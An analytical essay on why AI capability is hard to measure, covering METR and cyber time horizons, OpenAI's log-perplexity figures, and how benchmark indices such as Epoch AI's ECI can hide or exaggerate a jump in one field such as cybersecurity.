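*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR estimated in January that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and at that rate the interval spans about eleven months of progress. It could easily contain the seven-month lead Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. Comparisons between two models tested on the same tasks are somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests, because the models share part of the error.

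Changing the tasks also changes the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. At the new suite's doubling time of 89 days, GPT-5's increase equals nearly two months of progress. The doubling time on the old tasks was 109 days.

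Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of analysis, and METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that this choice matters more as models complete more of the task suite. Correcting one mistake in the fit lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. A reader who mixes values from before and after the correction could mistake its effect for a slowdown in progress.

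METR has since extended the suite. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are far longer than before and some are more open-ended. Some abilities still improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can raise the 16-hour limit, but one number still cannot describe a model that is strong on checkable work and weak on judgment.

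### Horizons in cybersecurity alone

A time horizon based on one field avoids the dilution. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, so the cyber horizon showed the gain that is hard to see in a mixed measure.

The apparent size of a gain still depends on the trend it is compared with. Suppose a new model arrives six months after the last and has a cyber horizon eight times as long, which is three doublings. It is 18 months ahead of the trend if the horizon doubles every 8 months, as estimated earlier, but only about 8 months ahead if it doubles every 4.7 months.

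Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that time horizons doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens per task.

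*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a budget of ten million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals ten months of progress at the recent rate, with no change to the model. Part of it may come from the second attempt, since only the failed tasks got another run. A jump in cyber horizon between two models is therefore hard to judge unless both had the same token budget and number of attempts.

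Joining separate studies can be misleading. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (June 2025), Peters tested models on five cyber benchmarks with single attempts. He found that the best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, and that the horizon doubled about every five months. At that rate, reaching Lyptus's three hours would take nearly five doublings, or about two years, but only about eight months separate Peters's measurement from the models Lyptus tested. Those models therefore appear to be well over a year ahead of the trend, probably mostly because the tasks and test conditions differed.

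| Source | Field | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | Offensive cybersecurity | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| Peters, June 2025 | Offensive cybersecurity | About 5 months |

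The rates come from different tasks, models and periods, so the table does not show that cybersecurity lags behind software in general. A domain horizon is most useful within one series, where the tasks and budgets stay the same.

### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity needs no tasks, human testers or scoring rules for answers. A model reads a text it was not trained on and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has $N$ tokens, its log-perplexity is

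$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Take a text with two tokens to predict. A model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 20% has errors of 0.69 and 1.61, so its log-perplexity $L$, the average of the two, is 1.15. Another model that gave them 50% and 40% scores 0.80, which is better. Perplexity is $e^L$, or about 3.2 for the first model, which means that model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

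On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its internal figures in a post by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. The figures are for base models, which have gone through pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) but not the later training that turns them into products. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot kept out of training.

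Microsoft soon added a figure of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in his AI newsletter. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text, and its model uses the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The table converts each value into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

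| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | (not in his post) |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

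### Do new abilities come from better prediction?

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods bring them out. GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought (intermediate steps written out before an answer) productively, which led OpenAI to build its reasoning models. On his account, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. He says benchmarks quickly become useless but progress in pretraining should remain informative, so he proposes log-perplexity as a shared measure for the industry, including as one basis for common limits on development.

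The years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are the hardest for this argument to explain. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between the two base models, although they are almost three years apart. Over most of that period, scores on the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics test rose from 1% for GPT-4 to 91% for GPT-5. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model. Someone who tracked only log-perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

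Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly raises ability without lowering log-perplexity. He could still argue that GPT-4 had the ability in latent form and that OpenAI later learned to elicit it. This defence is plausible, but it makes log-perplexity less useful as a warning. If a latent ability can take years to elicit, a jump can come at any time without a change in log-perplexity.

No one could predict from the measure which abilities would appear. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, making the same point more bluntly. Matching values to abilities afterwards is weak evidence, because one could do the same with almost any measure that improves over time. Mowshowitz accepts the correlation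 but asks how much of it reflects everything improving together.

Some independent evidence supports Pachocki's view. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out a chain of thought, which removes one of the main contributions of reasoning. The estimated 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier forecast that such horizons might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Reaching this range early fits the steep fall in log-perplexity that OpenAI reports for 2026. The result is not proof, because later training may also improve quick answers and Astra came close to exhausting the test suite.

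Microsoft's model could provide a better test. Suleyman puts its log-perplexity in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In October, Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that Microsoft had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, apparently the same model, but had not finished its later training. If log-perplexity largely determines what later training can bring out, the finished model should be able to approach GPT-5.6 Sol in mathematics and cybersecurity. A large, lasting gap would suggest that the training data and later methods matter more than Pachocki's account implies.

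Nobody outside Anthropic can yet test whether Claude Mythos Preview's cyber gain came with an unusual improvement in prediction. Anthropic had not published log-perplexity figures when Mowshowitz wrote, and he thought the rules following its stock-market listing might keep it from doing so before mid-December.

### Measurement problems and replies

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of prediction loss. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. The measure does not correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable.

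The size of an improvement depends on this unknown floor. Suppose log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.69. The model has removed about a fifth of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.40, and almost half if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a flattening curve would not necessarily mean slower progress.

Tokenisers create a further problem because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models find a 100-byte passage equally predictable, with a total error of 20. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the models score 0.80 and 1.00. Suleyman suggests that companies might report bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the original text:

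$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models then score 0.29.

The same issue may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not be corrected for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokeniser that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens raises the error per token. With 10% fewer tokens, for example, a model that would have scored 0.82 under the old tokeniser scores 0.91, the same as GPT-4. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real progress in pretraining during the flat years. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the whole series in bits per byte.

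The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. A small sample affects comparisons between models less than the values themselves, because every model is tested on the same passages. It could still distort comparisons if those passages happen to suit the newer models, for instance because those models were trained on more code of the same kind. The obvious check is to test the models on a second, unrelated text.

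Using code also makes the figure less general than a single number for intelligence should be. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, and says he chose it because OpenAI relies on it most today. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity across many kinds of text, because a result on one kind may not carry over to others. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS point out that low perplexity does not guarantee truth. A model's score improves when it predicts a common error that appears in the text.

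Mowshowitz considers log-perplexity useful despite these problems, because the trend across one company's models is informative even when companies cannot be compared. This seems right for broad trends in pretraining, but a jump in one skill is much harder to see because the measure averages over every token. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular hacking skill, and a new model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token in those cases from 5% to 50%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 2.3, but the average falls by only 0.0023. A log-perplexity of 0.800 becomes 0.798, and both round to 0.80.

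## How a jump in one domain gets lost in the index

An average over every token can hide a tenfold improvement in one skill, and an average over benchmarks can do much the same. A benchmark index can also miss a jump because of how its makers choose the tests, estimate their difficulty and set the scale. To compare these effects, suppose a new model is seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and exactly on trend in everything else. On a scale that rises by 15 points a year, close to the ECI's recent pace, its cybersecurity ability is 8.75 points above trend. These effects determine how much of that lead reaches the general index.

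### Fields without benchmarks

A field with no benchmarks has no weight, so a model could go from useless to expert in it without moving the index. Cybersecurity comes close to this in the ECI. Epoch AI writes that the general pool contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", and it added 34 of them to build its separate cybersecurity index. Ho and colleagues' original data set of 38 benchmarks had one for cybersecurity, Cybench. They thought their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

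The Artificial Analysis index has no cybersecurity benchmark either, but one of its benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, includes some security tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 a 10% weight, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists security as one of seven fields covered by the 66 tasks. If each field had the same number of tasks, security would have about nine, worth 1.4% of the index. A model that went from 20% to 70% on those nine tasks would gain 0.7 index points.

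The same gain would probably have counted for more in June. Version 4.1 of the index gave a 16% weight to an older version of Terminal-Bench, in which security was one of five fields. By the same rough estimate, the model would have gained 1.6 points. The index may therefore have lost half its sensitivity to hacking skill in a few months, as a side effect of routine updates.

Maintaining a benchmark can also reduce the number of tasks in a domain. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks, two of them because current models always solved them and two because of refusals. Terminal-Bench's maintainers report that most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceeded the length limit. Developers train models to refuse many hacking requests, so refusals are probably more common on security tasks than on tasks such as data processing. A refused task counts as a failure, so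 a model with strong hacking skills and strict safeguards can look weak. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that blocked questions may lower some scores but considers the effect immaterial. That is plausible for the index as a whole, but on nine security tasks a few refusals could hide most of a jump.

Even if the pool includes a suitable benchmark, the new model may have no usable score on it. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed one of its cyber ranges in 3 out of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI could not use this result even in its cybersecurity index, because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. Epoch also found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so a jump in that skill would not show up in any index built on public benchmarks, even a specialised one.

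Readers can easily find gaps like these by checking which benchmarks a model has scores on. The full list of benchmarks in the pool can be misleading, since most models have scores on only a small part of it. If a model has no scores in a field, its index value is no evidence for or against a jump there.

### Dilution among many benchmarks

If the score on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks rises from 20% to 70% and the others stay the same, the average rises by 5 points. It would also rise by 5 points if every score rose by 5 points. Someone who saw only the average could not tell a large gain in one domain from a small gain in all of them.

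In a fitted index no table of weights exists, but a reader can derive them from the least-squares method.

1. Start with a model whose scores all lie on the fitted curves. Its score on benchmark $b$ is $p_b = \sigma(\alpha_b(C - D_b))$.
2. Near that point, one extra point of capability raises the expected score by $g_b = \alpha_b\,p_b(1-p_b)$, which is the steepness of the curve there.
3. Now let the model's ability on benchmark $b$ exceed its general level by a small amount $\delta_b$. Its score becomes roughly $p_b + g_b\delta_b$.
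4. If the fit raises the model's index value by $\Delta$, the predicted score becomes roughly $p_b + g_b\Delta$, and the remaining error is $g_b(\delta_b - \Delta)$.
5. Least squares chooses the $\Delta$ that makes $\sum_b g_b^2(\delta_b - \Delta)^2$ as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_b g_b^2\,\delta_b}{\sum_b g_b^2}$$

The index therefore moves by the average of the gains on the individual benchmarks, weighted by the square of each benchmark's steepness.

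The ECI had 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, by Epoch AI's count. Suppose that the new model took all of them, that they are equally informative, and that one covers cybersecurity. The gain of 8.75 points then raises the index by 8.75/41, or about 0.2 points, which is about five days of ordinary progress. The number of days doesn't depend on the assumed pace of 15 points a year, because it is seven months divided by 41.

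This calculation treats the curves as straight lines, which is reasonable for moderate gains but not for very large ones. It also assumes that every other score is on trend, so the five-day figure is right only for a gain confined to cybersecurity. A model that has become much better at exploiting software has probably improved at other programming too, which would also raise the index through its coding benchmarks.

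A field's weight in the index also depends on how many tests the model has taken. Ho and colleagues had about seven scores per model on average. If one of seven equally informative scores is in cybersecurity, the seven-month gain moves the index by one month. More tests in other fields therefore make a narrow jump harder to see, although they make the index a better measure of general ability.

Counting a field's benchmarks gives only a rough estimate of its weight in the index, because some benchmarks are more informative than others. A score's weight depends on the square of the benchmark's slope, so a mid-range score on ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight of one on the less steep WeirdML. A single cybersecurity benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, in a pool with 40 others like WeirdML, would have about 15% of the total weight. The same gain would then move the index by a month instead of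 five days.

An index of general ability should move little when one field out of many improves, so dilution isn't a defect in itself. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI values despite being very capable in their own field. A flat index is therefore not evidence that no field has jumped. A jump in one field shows up as one score far above the level that the model's index value predicts, while its other scores are close to their predicted levels.

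### Scores near the top or bottom

How much a gain raises a benchmark score depends on the starting score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.082, about the same as WeirdML's, a gain of 8.75 points equals 0.72 logits. A logit is the unit of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the scale on which the S-curve becomes a straight line. The table shows how much a gain of 0.72 logits raises each of five starting scores. It also gives the benchmark's weight at each starting score, relative to a benchmark at 50% with the same slope.

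| Score before | Score after | Visible gain | Relative weight, least squares | Relative weight, Epoch's current noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 4.8 points | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 67.3% | 17.3 points | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 89.1% | 9.1 points | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Under least squares, a benchmark at 95% has about 1/28 of the weight of one at 50%. The curve is flatter at 95%, which reduces the weight twice: the score moves less, and the index would have to change a great deal to match even that small movement. If the only cybersecurity benchmark is at 95% and 40 others are at 50%, the seven-month gain raises the index by less than it normally rises in five hours.

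The last column is closer to how the ECI works today, because Epoch AI's current noise model gives more weight to small differences near 0% and 100%. A benchmark's weight is then roughly proportional to $\alpha_b^2\,p_b(1-p_b)/\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_b$ is its noise. At 95% this is about a fifth of the weight at 50%, and the five hours become about a day, which is still too small to notice in practice. Epoch's domain indices still use least squares to estimate models' capabilities, so the 1/28 still applies to them.

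Faulty tasks add to this problem because they can make a saturated benchmark look unsaturated. ExploitGym tests whether models can use 898 known vulnerabilities to run their own code. Its makers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow this in the default setting. If the true maximum score is 65%, a model with a raw score of 62% has already reached 95% of that maximum. A further gain of 0.72 logits would raise its raw score by only 1.6 points.

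An index that used the raw score would make a second error by treating 62% as a mid-range result and giving the benchmark nearly full weight. The curve would then register the rise from 62% to 63.4% as a gain of 0.07 logits, a tenth of the real one, so a seven-month gain would appear as three weeks before any dilution. Epoch's rescaling avoids this only if its estimate of the maximum is right. On CyberGym, which asks models to crash programs using known vulnerabilities, Epoch suspects that even its maximum of 95% is too high. For ExploitGym, Epoch's results hardly changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

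When the best scores on a benchmark are bunched together and hardly rise between releases, it helps to look at failures as well as successes, since going from 95% to 97.5% halves the failure rate. The security company XBOW reports success odds, the number of successes per failure. A gain of 0.72 logits roughly doubles these odds from any starting point, such as from 1 to 2 or from 19 to 39.

### When the benchmark's difficulty changes instead

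The derivation above held each benchmark's difficulty fixed, but the general ECI estimates difficulty and capability together. An unexpectedly high score can therefore mean that the model is more capable than its other results suggest, or that the benchmark is easier than earlier results suggested. The fit adjusts both estimates, and the one based on less evidence changes more.

A small extension of the formula shows by how much. Let the new model have $K$ other scores, all on trend, and let $n$ earlier models have taken the benchmark with the surprising result. If all scores are equally informative and the earlier models' capabilities stay fixed, then

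$$\Delta = \frac{\delta}{K + 1 + K/n}$$

With 40 other scores and 20 earlier models, the result is still about five days, so refitting hardly matters for an established benchmark. With only one earlier model, the result falls to two and a half days because refitting lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty by 4.3 points, about half of the 8.75-point surprise.

Hard new benchmarks are the most affected, and they also have the most room to show a jump. Suppose ten earlier models each scored 5% on the test. Scores this low contain little information, so under least squares the ten together count as about a third of one mid-range score. The seven-month gain then moves the index by about a day and a half, or about three and a half days with the weights from Epoch's current noise model. These figures are rough because the straight-line approximation is poor near the floor.

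Some of the drop in estimated difficulty is justified, because the fit probably overestimated how hard such benchmarks were. But a single surprising score is not enough to tell whether the benchmark's difficulty was overestimated or the model's ability really jumped, and the published index mixes the two effects.

The Bayesian version of the ECI can also discount a surprising result, because it estimates how noisy each benchmark is. One result far from the curve raises the benchmark's estimated noise and lowers its weight. If the estimated noise rises from 10 percentage points to 14, the weight falls by about half.

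To detect this, a reader can compare the benchmark's estimated difficulty and noise before and after the new model's release. A sudden drop in difficulty or rise in noise suggests that the fit has attributed part of the jump to the benchmark. A more direct check is to freeze every benchmark's difficulty and slope at their pre-release values and fit only the new model's capability. Epoch's domain indices also fix benchmark values in their last step, but those values come from a joint fit that may already include the new model.

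### Error bars wider than the movement

Even without these losses, a change of 0.2 points would be too small to notice. Suppose each benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and noise of 10 percentage points. One mid-range score then estimates a model's capability with a standard error of 4 ECI points. With 41 such scores, the 90% interval is about ±1 point, or 25 days of trend. The seven-month gain in cybersecurity moves the estimate by 0.2 points, or five days.

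A bigger jump would not be much more visible in the index, because no score can exceed 100%. If the model went from 50% to 100% on its only cybersecurity benchmark, least squares would raise its index value by about half a point, which is still inside the interval. A perfect score would have a larger effect on Epoch's current fit, because its noise model treats such a result as very unlikely. But the fit might also produce a higher noise estimate for the benchmark.

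Frontier models have nearly saturated many tests, so often only some of their scores are informative. With four mid-range scores, the interval grows to 3.3 points on either side, or about 80 days. Uncertainty about the difficulty of new benchmarks widens it further. Ho and colleagues found much larger error bars on difficulty for the newest tests than for older ones.

More tests in the relevant field narrow the interval, but it can still be wide. Epoch AI used about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks for its estimate of seven months, and its 90% interval still ran from 3 to 13 months. If an interval includes the trend, the result is compatible with no jump, but it may be equally compatible with a large one. Checking both ends of the interval shows whether a large jump is still plausible.

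### Rescaling every field to the same pace

A separate index for each field helps a great deal to reveal a single jump, but the way Epoch AI calculates its domain indices hides lasting differences in how fast fields progress.

A jump in one domain can get lost because of how the slopes are fitted. Suppose scores on mathematics benchmarks rise by 2.4 logits a year and scores on writing benchmarks by 1.2, while the general index rises by 15 points. The general fit then gives the mathematics benchmarks a slope of 0.16 and the writing benchmarks a slope of 0.08. When the makers use these slopes to calculate an index for each field, they divide 2.4 by 0.16 and 1.2 by 0.08, so both indices rise by 15 points a year even though mathematics improved twice as fast in logits.

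The anchors can also hide a jump in one domain. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have the same values in every domain index as in the general one, so the gap between them is always exactly 20 points. If GPT-5 had made a large jump in one domain, its value there would still be 150, and other models would look weaker in comparison.

Epoch AI warns against using the domain indices to compare long-term progress between fields, but says they can reveal one-off jumps. This is correct for a jump measured in months of progress, because stretching the scale changes the jump and the yearly trend by the same factor. A lasting increase in pace is harder to detect. As new benchmarks with scores only for recent models are added, the fitted slopes will probably match the faster pace, and part of the field's lead may then disappear from the recalculated series.

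When the lines for several fields rise in parallel for years, it is worth checking whether the method forces them to. Comparing how fast two fields are progressing requires a measure that is not tied by design to a general index, such as a separate time horizon for each field.

### When the index exaggerates a narrow gain

All these effects can also exaggerate a jump instead of hiding it. If an index contains many benchmarks from one field, a gain in that field looks like general progress.

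In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together have 40% of the weight. All three test a model's ability to write code or work on the command line. A model that improved by 20 percentage points on each would gain 8 index points, even if it were no better at office work or at answering factual questions. The scientific tasks also require knowledge of their subjects, but the three tests overlap enough that a better command-line agent could score higher on all of them.

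The same thing would happen in the ECI if someone added all 34 extra benchmarks to the general pool to fix its poor coverage of cybersecurity. The pool would grow from 41 benchmarks to 75, 35 of them on cybersecurity. With equal weights, a seven-month gain in that field would raise the general index by 4.1 points, or more than three months of trend. With one cybersecurity benchmark out of 41, the same model gained five days of trend. Neither result is neutral, because choosing how many tests to include from each field is a judgment about how much that field should count. Fixing each field's total weight in advance, as Artificial Analysis does for its four categories, at least makes that judgment explicit.

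The selection of tests a model has taken can skew its ECI value even when the whole pool is balanced. If a model specialised in programming has only the minimum of four informative scores, all on programming tests, its general ECI value reflects its full lead in that field. Epoch's warning that specialised models may get low values applies only if they have also taken tests in their weaker fields.

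Developers can cause a similar error by training for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively than others. If so, the index overstates those models' capabilities and understates how far they trail the best proprietary ones.

Recalculating the index without one field reveals this kind of exaggeration. If a model is three months ahead of trend with all benchmarks included but exactly on trend without the programming tests, the gain is confined to programming. If the lead shrinks only a little, the improvement is probably broader. The recalculation is easy for an average when category scores are published, but a fitted index has to be refitted.

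### A checklist for reading a published index

1. List the model's own scores in the field of interest. If it has none, look for other evidence, because the index cannot help.
2. Estimate the field's weight, from the published table for an average or from $g_b^2$ for a least-squares fit. Multiply it by the smallest jump worth noticing and compare the result with the margin of error. For a six-month jump on one of 41 equal benchmarks, this means comparing four days with a margin of about 25.
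3. For each relevant benchmark, find the highest attainable score and check whether refusals count as failures. Compare models by their success odds if they score above about 90% of the maximum.
4. Keep a copy of the benchmark difficulties from before the release. If one falls sharply afterwards, recalculate the model's value with the old difficulties.
5. Find out how the makers set the scale before comparing the pace of different fields.
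6. If the index has risen, recalculate it without each field in turn to see whether the gain depends on one of them.

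## Checking whether one number describes the models

The ECI equation gives each model a single capability number and treats every departure from the curve as noise. If that were exactly right, performance in one field could not jump on its own, and a cybersecurity score far above the curve would be luck. Index makers can check this by looking for patterns in the departures, estimating how many separate abilities the scores reflect, or testing whether several abilities predict unseen scores better than one does.

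### Inspecting the residuals

A residual is a model's actual score on a benchmark minus the score its index value predicts. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against the ECI, so readers can work out residuals themselves:

1. Find the expected score for the model's ECI value on the benchmark's curve.
2. Subtract it from the actual score.
3. Divide the result by the benchmark's noise at that expected score, to see how surprising it is.
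4. Convert both scores to logits, subtract, and divide by the slope. This gives the residual in ECI points.
5. Sort the residuals by field and by developer. If one ability explains the scores, no pattern should appear.

For example, a model with an ECI of 150 would be expected to score 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark with a difficulty of 145, a slope of 0.1 and noise of 10 percentage points. If it scores 80%, the residual is 18 percentage points. That is equivalent to 8.9 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at 15 points a year. The noise at an expected score of 62% is 9.7 percentage points, so the residual is less than two standard deviations above zero and could be luck. If three cybersecurity benchmarks with independent noise all show the same residual, their average is more than three standard errors above zero, and luck is a poor explanation.

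Residuals calculated from a published index are slightly too small, because the surprisingly high score also raised the index value. Recalculating the index without that score corrects this.

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores in this way for the method behind the ECI. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variance on average ($R^2 = 0.71$) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit is good but leaves room for sizeable misses. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the typical miss at an $R^2$ of 0.81 is about 11 points. A miss of that size equals three and a half months of progress near the middle of a curve with a slope of 0.1.

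Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different skills.

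### Counting the abilities

Principal components analysis looks for such patterns in all the benchmarks at once. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible, then the weighted sum that captures most of what is left, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to the data behind the ECI. A typical analysis goes like this:

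1. Choose models and benchmarks with enough overlap. Epoch kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.
2. Convert the scores to logits and fill the gaps. Epoch estimated each missing score from the five nearest neighbours in the data.
3. Give every benchmark a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the correlation between each pair.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of this correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one component, and dividing it by the number of benchmarks gives that component's share.
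5. Repeat the analysis on random data of the same shape, and keep only the components that are larger than their random counterparts. This step is called parallel analysis.
6. Read the weights to see which benchmarks make up each component.

If all pairs of $K$ benchmarks have the same correlation $r$, the share of the first component is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains 77% of the variance in their scores. It would still explain 20% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and more in a small sample because of chance correlations, so the share should be compared with the share for random data.

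Factor analysis is similar, but it separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one. Neither method can identify an ability that only one benchmark measures, because a result on a single test could equally come from a quirk of that test. The general ECI includes so few cybersecurity benchmarks that an analysis of its scores could hardly find a separate hacking ability even if one existed.

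### The case for one number

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test would.

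Studies with different samples also find one dominant component. In Epoch AI's analysis, it captured about half the variance and had positive, fairly similar weights on the main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. On human intelligence test batteries, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

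A single number can also predict a result that was not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest, where the $R^2$ was 0.85. Eighteen individual benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for the same test, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

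Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that language models may have one dominant ability because they are all trained to predict internet text. A general index may also predict a model's next coding result better than a coding ability estimated from two noisy scores, because the index averages out the noise of many tests.

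### Signs of further abilities

Part of the correlation comes from models improving over time. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates therefore show higher correlations. The same applies to the $R^2$ of 0.85, since time horizons and capability estimates both rose over the years.

Krakauer removed the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the deviations. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, so a general factor remains after the correction, at least among these 19 models. Model size is another possible cause of this factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for size,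 because larger models do better at most things. A method that separated size from ability fitted results from a leaderboard of open models better than ordinary factor analysis did.

Krakauer also looked at four periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following months and 64% after reasoning models arrived. The decline could mean that models have begun to specialise, but the last figure comes from only four models. With four models there are at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance, and often more than half, even if the scores were random.

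After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Most of the other correlations turned negative, largely because of arithmetic rather than a trade-off between skills. Removing the general factor forces a model's five residuals to roughly cancel out, and if their variances are equal, their average correlation has to be $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairs are therefore better evidence of separate abilities than the negative ones.

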